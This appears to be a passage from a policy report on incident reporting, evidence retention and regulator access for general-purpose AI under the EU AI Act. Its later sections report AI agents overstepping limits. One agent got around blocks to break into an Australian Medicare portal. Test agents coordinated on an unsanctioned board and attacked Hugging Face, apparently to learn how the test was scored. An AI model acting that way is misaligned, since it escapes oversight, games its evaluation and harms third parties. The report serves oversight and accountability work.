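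When a fault in a general-purpose model causes an incident, the report needs both its own incident number and a fault number shared with other reports of the same fault. Suppose 40 integrators using the same faulty version each report one event. An authority would see 40 products failing separately if the reports had only incident numbers, but if they all had the same single number, it would see one incident and could overlook the other 39. Having both numbers also makes corrections easier. If the model company later finds that six of the events had another cause, it can remove the fault number from those six without losing the reports. Software security already uses CVE numbers in a similar way, so that many suppliers can refer to the same vulnerability.

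### Turning weak reports into a signal

Drug safety teams detect signals by looking for combinations of medicine and reaction that appear more often than expected. A common measure is the reporting odds ratio, which compares how often a reaction appears in reports about one medicine with how often it appears in reports about others. The figures below are illustrative.

| | Liver failure | Other reactions |
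|---|---|---|
| The blood-pressure tablet | *a* = 12 | *b* = 388 |
| All other medicines | *c* = 300 | *d* = 29,700 |

The ratio is

*(a × d) ÷ (b × c) = (12 × 29,700) ÷ (388 × 300) ≈ 3.1*

The odds that a report mentions liver failure are about three times as high for the tablet as for other medicines. To allow for chance, analysts calculate a 95% confidence interval by taking the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, adding and subtracting 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*), and exponentiating both results. Here the interval runs from 1.7 to 5.5.

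*Respiratory adverse-event signals of four Bruton tyrosine kinase inhibitors*, a study of cancer medicines, required at least three cases and a lower limit above 1. It treated a finding as replicated only if it met both requirements separately in an American and a Japanese database. The tablet meets the first two requirements, which gives the company a reason to read the 12 cases closely but doesn't show that the tablet damages the liver.

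An AI company can use the same calculation to compare model versions. In the next example, the software firm has removed duplicates and sorted all its customers' reports by the version in use at the time.

| | Urgent call ranked too low | Other problems | Calls processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 60 | 40 | 2 million |
| Old version | 90 | 210 | 3 million |

The reporting odds ratio is (60 × 210) ÷ (40 × 90) = 3.5, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 5.6, which makes the new version look much worse at recognising emergencies. But the last column shows that both versions produced 30 reports of low rankings per million calls. Reports of other problems fell from 70 per million to 20, so low rankings now make up a larger share of the total. The new version is probably an improvement.

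If the new version had processed only 500,000 calls, the same 60 reports would mean 120 per million, four times the old rate. The firm should then consider withdrawing it. But the reporting odds ratio would still be 3.5, so the firm couldn't distinguish these two situations without a count of total use. The same limit applies to drug safety research. *Development of a Network-Based Signal Detection Tool* warns that a higher ratio doesn't mean a higher risk for an individual patient, partly because nobody knows exactly how many people took the medicine.

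The model company could also compare uses, for example to check whether reports of missed urgency are unusually common in emergency calls compared with hospital booking systems. But running many comparisons can produce false alarms. With 500 combinations of version, use and problem, about 12 would pass the lower-limit test by chance even if nothing was wrong. Analysts can require stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows, but they will then miss some real problems.

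### Knowing how much people use a model

Drug companies usually estimate use from sales, though patients may not take every tablet they buy. Inspectors in 2018–19 often found wrong sales and exposure figures in companies' periodic safety reports. Biological medicines can vary between batches when the manufacturing process changes. In five of nine inspections of companies that sell them, the inspectors found that the search for new risks fell short, in some cases because the company hadn't considered how many patients received each batch. The same mistake in AI would be to divide a model's incidents by the model's total use and overlook a bad version that ran for two weeks.

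A model company that runs its own model can do better, because it can count the requests each version handled for each customer. But one emergency call might involve three requests, and the company may not know that the requests concern emergency calls. The software firm can count the calls, so the contract should require it to send the model company monthly totals by version. If the firm reaches the model through a cloud platform, the model company may also need the cloud company's figures. If the weights were downloaded, the model company would have to ask every user it can find for their totals.

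Public incident databases contain much less information. Abraham, Chen and colleagues explain in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) that a rise in reports could come from more harm per use, more use or more willingness to report. For self-driving cars, they could divide incidents by the miles that companies must report to California's vehicle regulator. For deepfakes, they had to estimate use from the popularity of open-source tools on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They conclude that statistics alone can't show how serious a risk has become and that experts should interpret them.

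Usage counts don't correct for changes in reporting, either. If news of the woman's death prompts other call centres to report low rankings they once ignored, the number of reports per million calls will rise even though the software hasn't changed. The firm should therefore check a suspected signal by running both versions on the same test calls.

### Warning other integrators

Once testing confirms that an update made the model less cautious about vague symptoms, every integrator using it for similar work needs to know. Medical device law has detailed rules for similar notices. If a company finds that a software error can stop its infusion pump without sounding the alarm, the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires it to tell users without delay through a field safety notice. The notice must identify the affected devices, explain the fault and the danger without understating them, and clearly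 state what users should do.

Except in urgent cases, the manufacturer must send a draft of the notice to the authority, which can comment on it, before issuing the notice. The EU's standard template includes a reply form that a hospital can use to confirm it has received the notice and acted on it.

A model company can adapt most of this. The following notice is an illustration:

- **Affected:** version 7 of the model, in use since 28 February.
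- **Fault:** the model gives a low priority to about 6% of urgent test calls with vague symptoms, up from 2% in version 6.
- **Danger:** an ambulance may arrive too late.
- **What to do today:** return to version 6, or have a dispatcher review every low-priority call.
- **Still unknown:** whether the fault affects calls in languages other than English.
- **Reply:** confirm by noon tomorrow, and pass this notice to every customer that uses the product for medical calls.

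The last item matters because the warning can reach the call centre only through the software firm. The notice shouldn't name the city where the woman died unless the city agrees. If the fault is a way around the model's safeguards, the notice should explain how to block it without giving instructions that an attacker could copy.

The model company shouldn't wait to understand a fault's cause before warning other deployers. If a fault could plausibly kill someone and integrators can do something about it, a contract might require a notice within 24 hours of the first convincing test result. Notices about less serious faults could wait five days, and harmless faults could go into a monthly summary. Each notice should explain how certain the company is, because a mistaken warning could lead dozens of cities to abandon working software.

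The best interim measure depends on the fault.

| Measure | When it helps | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or return to an earlier version | An update caused the fault | Older faults come back, and the provider may have withdrawn that version |
| Switch off a tool | An agent changes data or spends money wrongly | Staff must do the work by hand |
| Add a filter or fixed rule | The fault follows a recognisable pattern, such as calls that mention jaw pain | It misses calls with different wording and raises false alarms |
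| Have people check outputs | The possible harm is serious and the cause is unknown | It is slow, and people overlook errors when most outputs are right |

OpenAI used two of these measures after its April 2025 update made GPT-4o overly flattering. The company finished releasing the update in ChatGPT on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the system instructions to limit the problem. On Monday it began returning users to the earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI later admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

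OpenAI could act this quickly because it ran both the model and the product. A software firm that writes its own system instructions wouldn't benefit from a change to ChatGPT's instructions. The firm would need a notice explaining what to change, or an earlier version of the model it could return to.

Sending a warning also does not guarantee that it reaches the people at risk. British rules give drug companies three to six months to put an updated safety leaflet into their packs. In 2018–19, inspectors found a company releasing many batches with leaflets that had been out of date for more than nine months and often lacked new warnings. MHRA's report on 2021–22 described another company that was still releasing outdated leaflets after an earlier inspection had criticised it for doing so. A model company should therefore track replies to its warnings. If 240 of 300 affected integrators confirm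 within a day, its staff can phone the other 60 the next morning.

### Handling thousands of customers

A model company could avoid negotiating with each integrator by using standard terms for everyone, stricter terms for high-stakes uses, or a clearing house (a shared body that receives reports and distributes warnings).

| | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Standard terms for all | Cheap, and small customers get the same warnings as large ones | Too demanding for a firm that writes product descriptions, or too weak for one that ranks emergency calls |
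| Stricter terms for high-stakes uses | Puts the effort where mistakes can injure people | The model company must know each customer's use, which may change |
| Shared clearing house | One form and one contact point, with a view across competing models | Companies must agree on funding, access and who decides to issue a warning |

Standard terms could require every integrator to report serious harm and every model company to warn of serious faults. Integrators in high-stakes fields would also reconcile their lists monthly, send usage totals and provide an emergency contact. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses could determine who has these extra duties, and companies with a listed use will need a written agreement with their suppliers anyway once the postponed rules apply. Integrators could declare their use at sign-up and whenever it changes. Some would forget or give a vague answer, so the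 basic duties still need to cover everyone.

A clearing house would reduce the number of reporting channels. If 1,000 integrators each used three of ten model companies, they would need 3,000 channels. With a clearing house, there would be 1,010, one for each integrator and model company. The clearing house could also find faults that no model company would see, such as an error in a speech-to-text tool that integrators combine with several different models.

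The drug industry's experience suggests this would take a long time. Van Stekelenborg's team discuss a global database that would hold each case once, but call it aspirational because lawmakers, doctors, regulators and companies would all have to support it. TransCelerate's *Modernizing ICSR Management* describes a project to demonstrate a similar idea, in which everyone could consult the latest version of a case on demand. An AI clearing house could start with much less, such as incident numbers, model versions, types of fault and warnings. Companies could keep their own recordings and logs, which would make the clearing house a less attractive target for hackers.

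### What it would cost a small firm

A ten-person software firm might reasonably object that a large model company can hire a safety team and it can't. Suppose the firm uses models from three companies and spends half an hour a month reconciling lists with each. That takes 18 hours a year, or six if it reconciles with a single clearing house instead. Reporting 20 significant events a year, at two hours each, would add 40 hours. Investigating a single death could take longer than all of this.

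The AI Act will require some of that work anyway. A firm that sells a high-risk system will have to investigate serious incidents and report them to an authority, and sending the model company a copy takes a few minutes. The remaining work is a better reason to simplify the duties than to drop them. Model companies could accept a common form, fill in the model version automatically and let a firm with no cases confirm this with one click. They could also search the reports for signals themselves, since a firm with 12 reports a year has too few to analyse.

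Firms should not be exempt just because they are small. Ten people can write software that ranks a million emergency calls, and the callers face the same danger as if a larger company had written it. A small firm whose product only writes shop descriptions could skip the monthly lists and report only if someone came to harm.

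## Preserving evidence and giving regulators access

After the software firm reports the woman's death, the authority may ask for the exact text that the model received. But the firm's contract with the model company may have let both companies delete that text. A reporting agreement therefore needs to specify what each company keeps, for how long, and who can see it.

### What an investigator needs

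The table is an illustration based on the emergency-call case.

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | What it could settle | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Call centre has the recording; software firm and model company may have the text | Whether the word "jaw" reached the model | Automatic deletion, or no storage at all |
| System instructions | Software firm | Whether the firm discouraged urgent rankings | The firm overwrites the old text |
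| Tool calls and replies | Software firm, and any outside toolmaker | What the software looked up or changed | The log keeps the request but not the reply |
| Model version and settings | Software firm knows what it asked for; model company knows what ran | Whether a rerun is a fair test | The model company withdraws the version |
| Classifier alerts | Whoever runs the classifier | Whether anyone had a warning | The alert survives without the text that set it off |
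| Change history | Each company, for its own part | What changed before the death | Staff don't record small changes |

Investigators also have to match these records to one another. A centre that takes 1,000 calls a day receives one about every 86 seconds. If its clock and the software firm's differ by five minutes, three or four calls could match the recorded time of the fatal call. A request identifier that all three companies store avoids this problem.

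### How evidence disappears

Model companies have good reasons to delete customers' data. Prompts can contain medical details or business secrets, and a company can't leak text it no longer has. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic by default deleted most of what business customers sent through their programming interfaces within 30 days. Both also offered some customers "zero data retention", under which the company doesn't store the text after answering a request. Retention periods vary between products and can change, so a firm should check the terms for the service it buys.

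The exceptions mostly concern misuse. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could keep exchanges for up to two years if its classifiers had flagged them, but the classifiers wouldn't flag an ordinary call just because it was ranked wrongly.

Suppose the call centre's manager links the death to the software 32 days after the call. Under a 30-day retention policy, the model company deleted its copy two days earlier. Under zero retention, it never kept one, so the software firm's log is the only record of what the model received. If the software firm deletes its logs after a week to protect callers' privacy, investigators have only the call recording and whatever was saved from the dispatcher's screen.

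Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. For emergency-call software, these duties start in December 2027. They don't bind the model company as a supplier, and the logs don't have to include the full text of each request.

A contract can fill the gap with a hold, a duty to stop deleting data once someone suspects an incident. Lawyers already use holds in court cases. In May 2025, a US court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright claim ordered OpenAI to keep outputs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect business customers with zero retention, because it stored none of their data.

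An illustrative hold might work as follows:

- **Trigger:** either company tells the other that it suspects the AI contributed to a death or serious harm. It needs no proof.
- **Scope:** the affected customer's requests for 24 hours on either side of the event, and the model's version, settings, alerts and changes over the previous 90 days.
- **Speed:** the recipient stops automatic deletion within four hours and confirms this in writing.
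- **Access:** only named investigators can read the text.
- **End:** the hold lasts until the authority closes its case, or for six months if no authority opens one.

A firm that chooses zero retention should keep its own log for longer than it usually takes to notice harm, because a hold can't recover text that nobody stored. Storage is rarely an obstacle, since 1,000 calls a day at 10 kilobytes each add up to less than two gigabytes in six months.

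The model company could still keep a record without the text. For each request, it would store the identifier, time, version, settings and a "hash", a short code calculated from the text. Changing even one word of the text would change the hash, so investigators could check whether the software firm's log matches what the model received. A hash may still count as personal data, and investigators cannot use it for this check if the firm has lost its log.

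### Stopping the harm without altering the evidence

Article 73(6) of the AI Act bars a firm from altering a system before informing the authority. This seems to conflict with the firm's duty to take corrective action without delay, especially if the software is still ranking heart attacks as minor.

The conflict is limited because the provider must inform the authority but needn't ask permission or wait for a reply. A short message may therefore be enough before an urgent repair. In the text Osborne Clarke published, the ban covers only an "investigation which involves altering the AI system" and doesn't mention repairs. A firm would be unwise to rely on that distinction, because the Commission's draft guidance counts software updates as possible alterations.

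The software firm can also avoid touching the version that failed. In this illustration, it takes five steps on the night it learns of the problem:

1. It stops sending live calls to the product, and dispatchers rank them by hand.
2. It saves a complete copy of the code, instructions, settings, speech-to-text component and logs.
3. It asks the model company to hold its records and keep the model version available.
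4. It tells the authority what it plans to change.
5. It repairs a second copy and puts that one into service.

If the first step would endanger callers, the firm could move them to an earlier version instead. It shouldn't wait an hour for the backup to finish before taking either measure.

The firm can't include the model in the untouched copy unless it runs downloaded weights, and saved instructions are of limited use if the model they were used with is no longer available. The contract should therefore require the model company to keep each version of the model for a fixed period after withdrawing it, perhaps two years, and to make it available for testing within five working days of a request.

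Keeping a model available for investigators need not be expensive. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which costs tens of dollars a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Running the model continuously costs far more, but investigators need it for only a few days. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but it didn't promise customers access to them. Investigators would also need the software and settings that were used with the weights.

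### How drug inspectors follow a contract

Every company licensed to sell a medicine in the EU must maintain a pharmacovigilance system master file, which describes how the company collects and assesses safety information. The file names the responsible person and lists the sites, databases, procedures and subcontracted tasks. Drug inspectors start with this file to see where to look. Authorities can ask for a copy at any time, and the company has seven days to send it.

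After an audit, the company must also add a note of the main findings to the file, and it can remove the note only after completing the corrections. An inspector can therefore see, for instance, that the Danish holder's last audit found late reports from Lisbon, and ask what happened next.

EU law lets inspectors examine the records and premises of a holder and of the firms it employs for safety work. Safety contracts must also provide for these inspections, so inspectors can follow a case from Copenhagen to the distributor's call log without first arguing about whether the distributor agreed to let them in.

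An AI version of the master file could contain:

- the person responsible for incident reporting, and an emergency contact
- each product, its suppliers and the dates on which it used each model version
- where every type of log is, when it expires and who can stop its deletion
- the reporting contracts and procedures
- open incidents, their deadlines and the dates of reports
- recent audits, including uncorrected findings

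The software firm could take much of this from the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act will require, which covers incident reporting and record-keeping. The main addition would be the map of evidence that other companies hold. The model company could write one file for all its integrators and give each one the parts that concern its service.

Audit rights are harder to copy. A model company with 1,000 integrators can't admit 1,000 audit teams a year, and each team could see information about the other integrators. The company could instead commission one independent audit and share the results with all of them. After a death, the integrator concerned could get separate access. DORA, the EU's rules on financial technology, similarly lets a bank and its supplier agree on other forms of assurance when an inspection would affect the supplier's other clients.

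The contract would still give the authority less than drug law does. Drug inspectors have statutory power over firms that do safety work for a licence holder. The model company supplies a component and does no safety reporting for the software firm, so a promise to cooperate with inspectors may be all that obliges it to take part in an investigation of that firm. If the model company broke that promise, the software firm could sue, but the authority would not gain the power to enter the model company's offices.

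### What the AI Office can demand

Article 75a, which the European Union added to the AI Act in 2026, gives the AI Office investigative powers over the AI systems that Article 75 places under the Office's exclusive supervision. These are mainly systems whose model and software come from the same company or corporate group.

The Office can ask a company for information by "simple request" or by formal decision. The company may decline a simple request, but risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. Under a formal decision, the company can also face a fine for an incomplete answer, and can ask the EU's Court of Justice to review the decision. The Office can use these powers before it opens a formal investigation.

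The Office can also inspect a company remotely or in person. Its officials may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms or files during the inspection. If national law requires a judge's authorisation, the Office must apply for it. The Office can also order a company to explain its system and give access to it, and can appoint outside experts to help.

Article 75a(6), which may matter most for incident investigations, lets the Office order a company to retain all data and documents needed to assess compliance. A prompt order could save a log that would otherwise be deleted within days. The Office has five years after an infringement to use its penalty powers, so without an order much of the evidence could be gone long before a case ends.

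A company that refuses to submit to an investigation or ignores a binding request risks a penalty for each day of delay, capped at 5% of its average daily income or turnover. The Office can also make a company's promises binding, so a model company might settle a case by promising to keep old versions of its models for two years.

### When another company made the model

In the emergency-call case, the software firm builds on someone else's model, so a national authority supervises its product. The table shows what changes for an investigator.

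| | One company makes the model and product | An integrator uses another company's model |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises the product | Usually the AI Office | National authority |
| How the investigator gets facts about the model | Directly from the company | From the integrator or model company, then through the AI Office |
| Does Article 75a allow an order to retain the model company's logs? | Yes | Not for the integrator's product |
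| How long the model company's evidence may take | The AI Office sets the period | Up to 30 days after the national authority asks the AI Office |

Even a case in the first column can involve two authorities. If the city bought a call-ranking product from the model company itself, the AI Office would supervise the company, but the national authority would still supervise the call centre as a deployer. Because the call centre belongs to a public body, the AI Office would need the national authority's help to access the centre's data.

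In the second column, the authority can demand full access to the software firm's documentation and the data sets used to develop its system. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. These powers don't help the authority get records the firm never had, such as the model's training history or the model company's change log.

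Suppose the model company is in California. The authority can write to it. A company from outside the EU also normally needs a representative in the Union who holds the model's technical documentation, but that documentation describes the model in general and won't include the fatal request. The company may also reply that only the Commission supervises general-purpose models. Once the authority has made "all appropriate efforts" to get the information itself, it can ask the AI Office for help under Article 75(3).

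Those efforts take time. In an illustrative case, the authority receives the software firm's report eight days after the call and writes to the model company on day 14. After waiting three weeks for an answer, it turns to the AI Office on day 35 and gets the information by day 65, but a log kept for only 30 days would have been deleted on day 30.

The AI Office has separate powers to demand information about models and to test them, but the articles granting those powers don't expressly include an order to retain logs like the one in Article 75a. The law is therefore least certain to protect the model company's evidence when that evidence is furthest from the authority. A hold clause in the software firm's contract could protect it on the first day.

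### The EU's inquiries to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission began using its powers over general-purpose models soon after those powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, announced the first formal requests for information late that month. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model, what access they gave to outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. Virkkunen didn't name the companies. Developers must answer formal requests. If a developer ignores the first, the Commission can send a second and impose a fine if it still doesn't reply.

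In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had left test environments and hacked other organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Among other things, the Office requested information on whether the companies run models in environments the models can't break out of. It isn't clear whether these were the August requests or a later round.

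According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could turn its inquiries into formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

Whether it can do so here depends partly on the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model's release. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers what the agents did. The exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system outside the laboratory. An agent that breaks out of a closed test doesn't easily fit that definition.

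Stanciuc describes a different route, which treats the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this because it requires providers of the most powerful models to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The argument seems more persuasive for a model already on sale than for one the company never released. Virkkunen considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026), but no court has ruled on the question.

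Two companies can avoid the same dispute by applying their contract's reporting and evidence duties to tests as well as live use. They should also keep logs long enough for slow inquiries. If the requests about the July attack on Hugging Face did arrive in October, logs kept for 30 days would have expired well before then.

### Secrets, personal data and legal advice

The software firm may not want to show its instructions to a model company that could launch a competing product. The model company may refuse to explain its training to a customer that also buys from its rivals. Their contract could let each company give sensitive material to the authority or an independent expert and share only the conclusions with its partner.

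Article 78 of the AI Act gives material some protection once it reaches an authority. Officials must protect trade secrets and source code, and may request only what is strictly necessary. They must also delete the data when they no longer need it, so companies can't rely on the authority to keep a copy. Article 78 doesn't stop authorities from exchanging information or warning the public.

An emergency call also contains health information. EU data protection law doesn't generally cover people who have died, but it covers the husband who made the call. Holding one evening's records is easier to justify than keeping every call for years. Investigators could work from a copy without names and addresses, but someone should keep the original under seal, because removing words can change how a model ranks the call.

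Legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers confidential, can also block regulators' access. In EU competition cases, the Court of Justice protects advice from independent lawyers but not from a company's own legal department. The AI Office might do the same, though nobody has tested this. American law can protect in-house advice too, so EU inspectors might be able to read a memo that would be confidential in California.

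Some companies have their lawyers commission the technical investigation in the hope of keeping it private, but this doesn't always work. In 2020, a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, partly because the bank would have needed a similar report anyway. AI companies would do better to separate factual records from legal advice from the start. The shared record would hold logs, test results and dates, and each company would keep its legal advice elsewhere, because sending it to a partner could forfeit its protection from disclosure.

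### Speaking to a regulator without permission

Confidentiality clauses commonly allow disclosures that the law requires. They may not cover a voluntary one, such as a software firm showing an authority the model company's emails about a week of near misses. The following clause is an illustration of how a contract could permit it:

> Either party may report an incident to an authority listed in the annex, answer its questions and give it relevant records, without the other party's consent. The confidentiality terms of this agreement do not prevent this. The disclosing party will mark the other party's trade secrets as confidential. It will also inform the other party of the disclosure within one working day, unless the authority asks it not to. Neither party may suspend or end the service, or raise its price, because the other made such a disclosure in good faith.

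A customer will sometimes report a half-understood fault and blame the wrong component, but the one-day notice lets the model company send its own account soon afterwards. The model company might prefer notice beforehand. For a voluntary report about a past event, 24 hours' warning would do little harm, as long as it doesn't become a right to object. When people are still in danger, the customer shouldn't have to wait before reporting.

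The clause could also become a bargaining tool. A deployer disputing its bill might threaten to call the regulator, and the provider would struggle to prove bad faith. Limiting the clause to incidents and relevant records reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Engineers may also write less down if they know that a partner can pass their messages to an authority. This is a serious drawback, because the investigation depends on candid exchanges between the two companies. But engineers may be wrong to expect privacy under any contract, since an authority with the power to demand their messages can already do so. The companies could help keep exchanges candid by letting staff mark early theories as unconfirmed and by agreeing not to treat those theories as admissions in a claim against each other.

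The list of authorities also needs care, because a model company could reasonably refuse to let customers send its secrets to just any government. The annex might start with the AI Office, the national authorities where the product is used and, for American customers, the state offices that receive incident reports. A firm reporting a security weakness could describe the danger immediately but withhold working attack instructions until the authority provides a secure channel.

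The call centre needs the same right in its contract with the software firm. Otherwise, it could know that the woman died and still need the firm's permission before volunteering what it knows about the software.

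## Gaps in coverage and reasons not to report

The call centre can at least complain to a company it has a contract with. In the summer of 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of an Australian government agency and of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Neither was using the agents, so a reporting clause between OpenAI and its customers would not have covered them.

### The Medicare portal

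On 18 June, OpenAI's research team used an internal model to look up public spending on medicine. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the agent tried other routes when websites blocked its requests, and gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It read non-public files and wrote files to the server. At the time of the press conference, investigators had found no sign that it had reached anyone's personal information.

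The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of messages that the government released to parliament.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
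| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells the national cybersecurity centre |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public |

OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach for the first 55 days. It found the breach while reviewing old training and test runs after the attack on Hugging Face, then took another 29 days to send the email. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports the company's explanation that it wanted to finish investigating so it could give a detailed account. OpenAI has since accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. It apologised in its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which says the breach happened "during internal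 training and evaluation".

If OpenAI had been obliged to send Australia a short first notice within 24 hours of 12 August, the agency would have heard 28 days earlier. But only a law or a public promise could have created that duty, because the agency wasn't a deployer and OpenAI was running its own model. No reporting duty would have shortened the first 55 days.

### The attack on Hugging Face

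Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing in July how well its agents could hack, with their safeguards deliberately reduced. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test was scored.

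Hugging Face detected the intrusion, removed the attackers and reported them to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company didn't know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out what had happened. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its systems, but nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's platform. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

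The two companies had a contract, but OpenAI was the customer. If the contract had required customers to report any attack coming from their own systems, OpenAI's duty would have begun on 20 July, when it found the evidence, and it contacted Hugging Face that day anyway. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal scholar's study of how to halt AI systems, points out that a private firm's own defences ended the intrusion, without help from any law on AI.

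A contract could still have helped with the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. Model companies could offer customers under attack a quick way to prove their identity and have such blocks lifted.

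The agents also used an account on the storage platform and an application that someone else ran on Modal, a cloud service. Like Hugging Face, the owners of the account and the application had no say in the test. Other agents have also misbehaved during tests. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of its own evaluation runs.

### Where the chain of contracts breaks

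Even in ordinary use, many people who could report a problem have no contract with anyone who could fix it.

The gap in coverage is clearest for downloadable models, because the developer and the integrator may never communicate. A developer can ask for an email address before each download, as some already do on Hugging Face, and use the addresses to send warnings. Those warnings would miss everyone who got a copy from somebody else. Collecting addresses also does little to encourage reports to the developer, since a firm that has modified the model may assume it caused the fault itself.

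Resellers also weaken the chain. If each company passes on 80% of the reports it should, a report that three companies must pass on has a 51% chance of arriving. A reseller may also hide its customers' names so that the supplier can't sell to them directly. A supplier can require each buyer to impose the same reporting terms on the next buyer, as the EU does for drug companies' subcontractors, but the supplier cannot easily check whether the fourth company in the chain has done so. If deployers report directly to the integrator instead, the reseller can protect its business with a clause that forbids the integrator from using the reports for sales.

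Products that combine models from different suppliers create a gap in coverage. The emergency-call software might use one company's model to turn speech into text and a rival's model to rank the call. Each supplier could test its own part, find nothing wrong and close the case. The software firm may be unable to show either supplier the other's logs without breaching a confidentiality clause. Its contracts should therefore let it share the relevant records with all the suppliers after an incident, or at least with one independent investigator. If a product chooses a model separately for each request, the firm also has to record which model answered.

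The woman's husband has no contract with the three companies that gives him a way to report the incident, and he probably doesn't know that software ranked his call. Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone who has grounds to think a company has broken the Act complain to the national authority, but that is of little use to someone who has never heard of the product. When callers' families complain, the call centre could help by telling them that it uses the software and by treating their complaints as possible incident reports.

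Contracts also end before all the harm has come to light. If the software firm changes suppliers in April and an inquest in June links a death to the old model, the firm may no longer owe the old supplier a report, although other cities still use that model. The duty to report events that happened during the contract should last for perhaps two years after it ends. Suppliers should also keep warning former customers, since a lender may need to review loans it refused using a model it has since dropped. These duties won't work if the firm goes bankrupt, so the call centre could keep its own copy of the logs.

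### Why a company might keep quiet

A company may prefer not to report a problem even when it has someone to tell. The husband's lawyers could present the software firm's report as an admission. The report could also trigger an indemnity (a promise to cover another company's losses) or lead the city to buy from a competitor. The dispatcher who overlooked the jaw pain may worry about losing their job. Some contracts create the opposite incentive, because a company that wants to claim under an indemnity or an insurance policy often has to give notice promptly.

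The Hugging Face case shows how much a victim and the company responsible can differ in their interest in disclosure. By late July, Hugging Face had published an in-depth account, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI published its long technical report about a month later, after investigating further, so the early contrast may partly reflect how much each company knew.

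Outside investigators feel some of the same pressure. OpenAI gave METR's team more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but it set the dates the team could examine and could remove non-public information from the published version. METR acknowledges that its team worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions and says OpenAI was very forthcoming. Since an independent evaluator had to consider how companies might react, a ten-person firm that depends on one large supplier surely will too.

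The following illustration puts numbers on the choice. The software firm finds that an update has misranked calls for a week without hurting anyone. Telling the city would take €5,000 of staff time and carry a 10% chance of losing a contract worth €200,000 over five years, so reporting costs €25,000 on average. A firm that thinks only of money will stay quiet if

*chance of discovery × penalty < cost of reporting*

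The table shows how large the penalty would have to be for staying silent to be worse than reporting. The audit raises the chance of discovery from 5% to 50%, and the no-penalty term stops the city from leaving because of a prompt report.

| Terms of the contract | Cost of reporting | Chance of discovery | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | €25,000 | 5% | €500,000 |
| No-penalty term only | €5,000 | 5% | €100,000 |
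| Audit only | €25,000 | 50% | €50,000 |
| Both | €5,000 | 50% | €10,000 |

If the contract caps damages at 12 months' fees, here €40,000, only the combination works. Real firms also care about callers' safety and their own reputation if someone exposes them, which would lower all four figures. But a near miss is still easy to hide, and a cap on damages limits what the other side can do about it.

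### How much goes unreported in medicine

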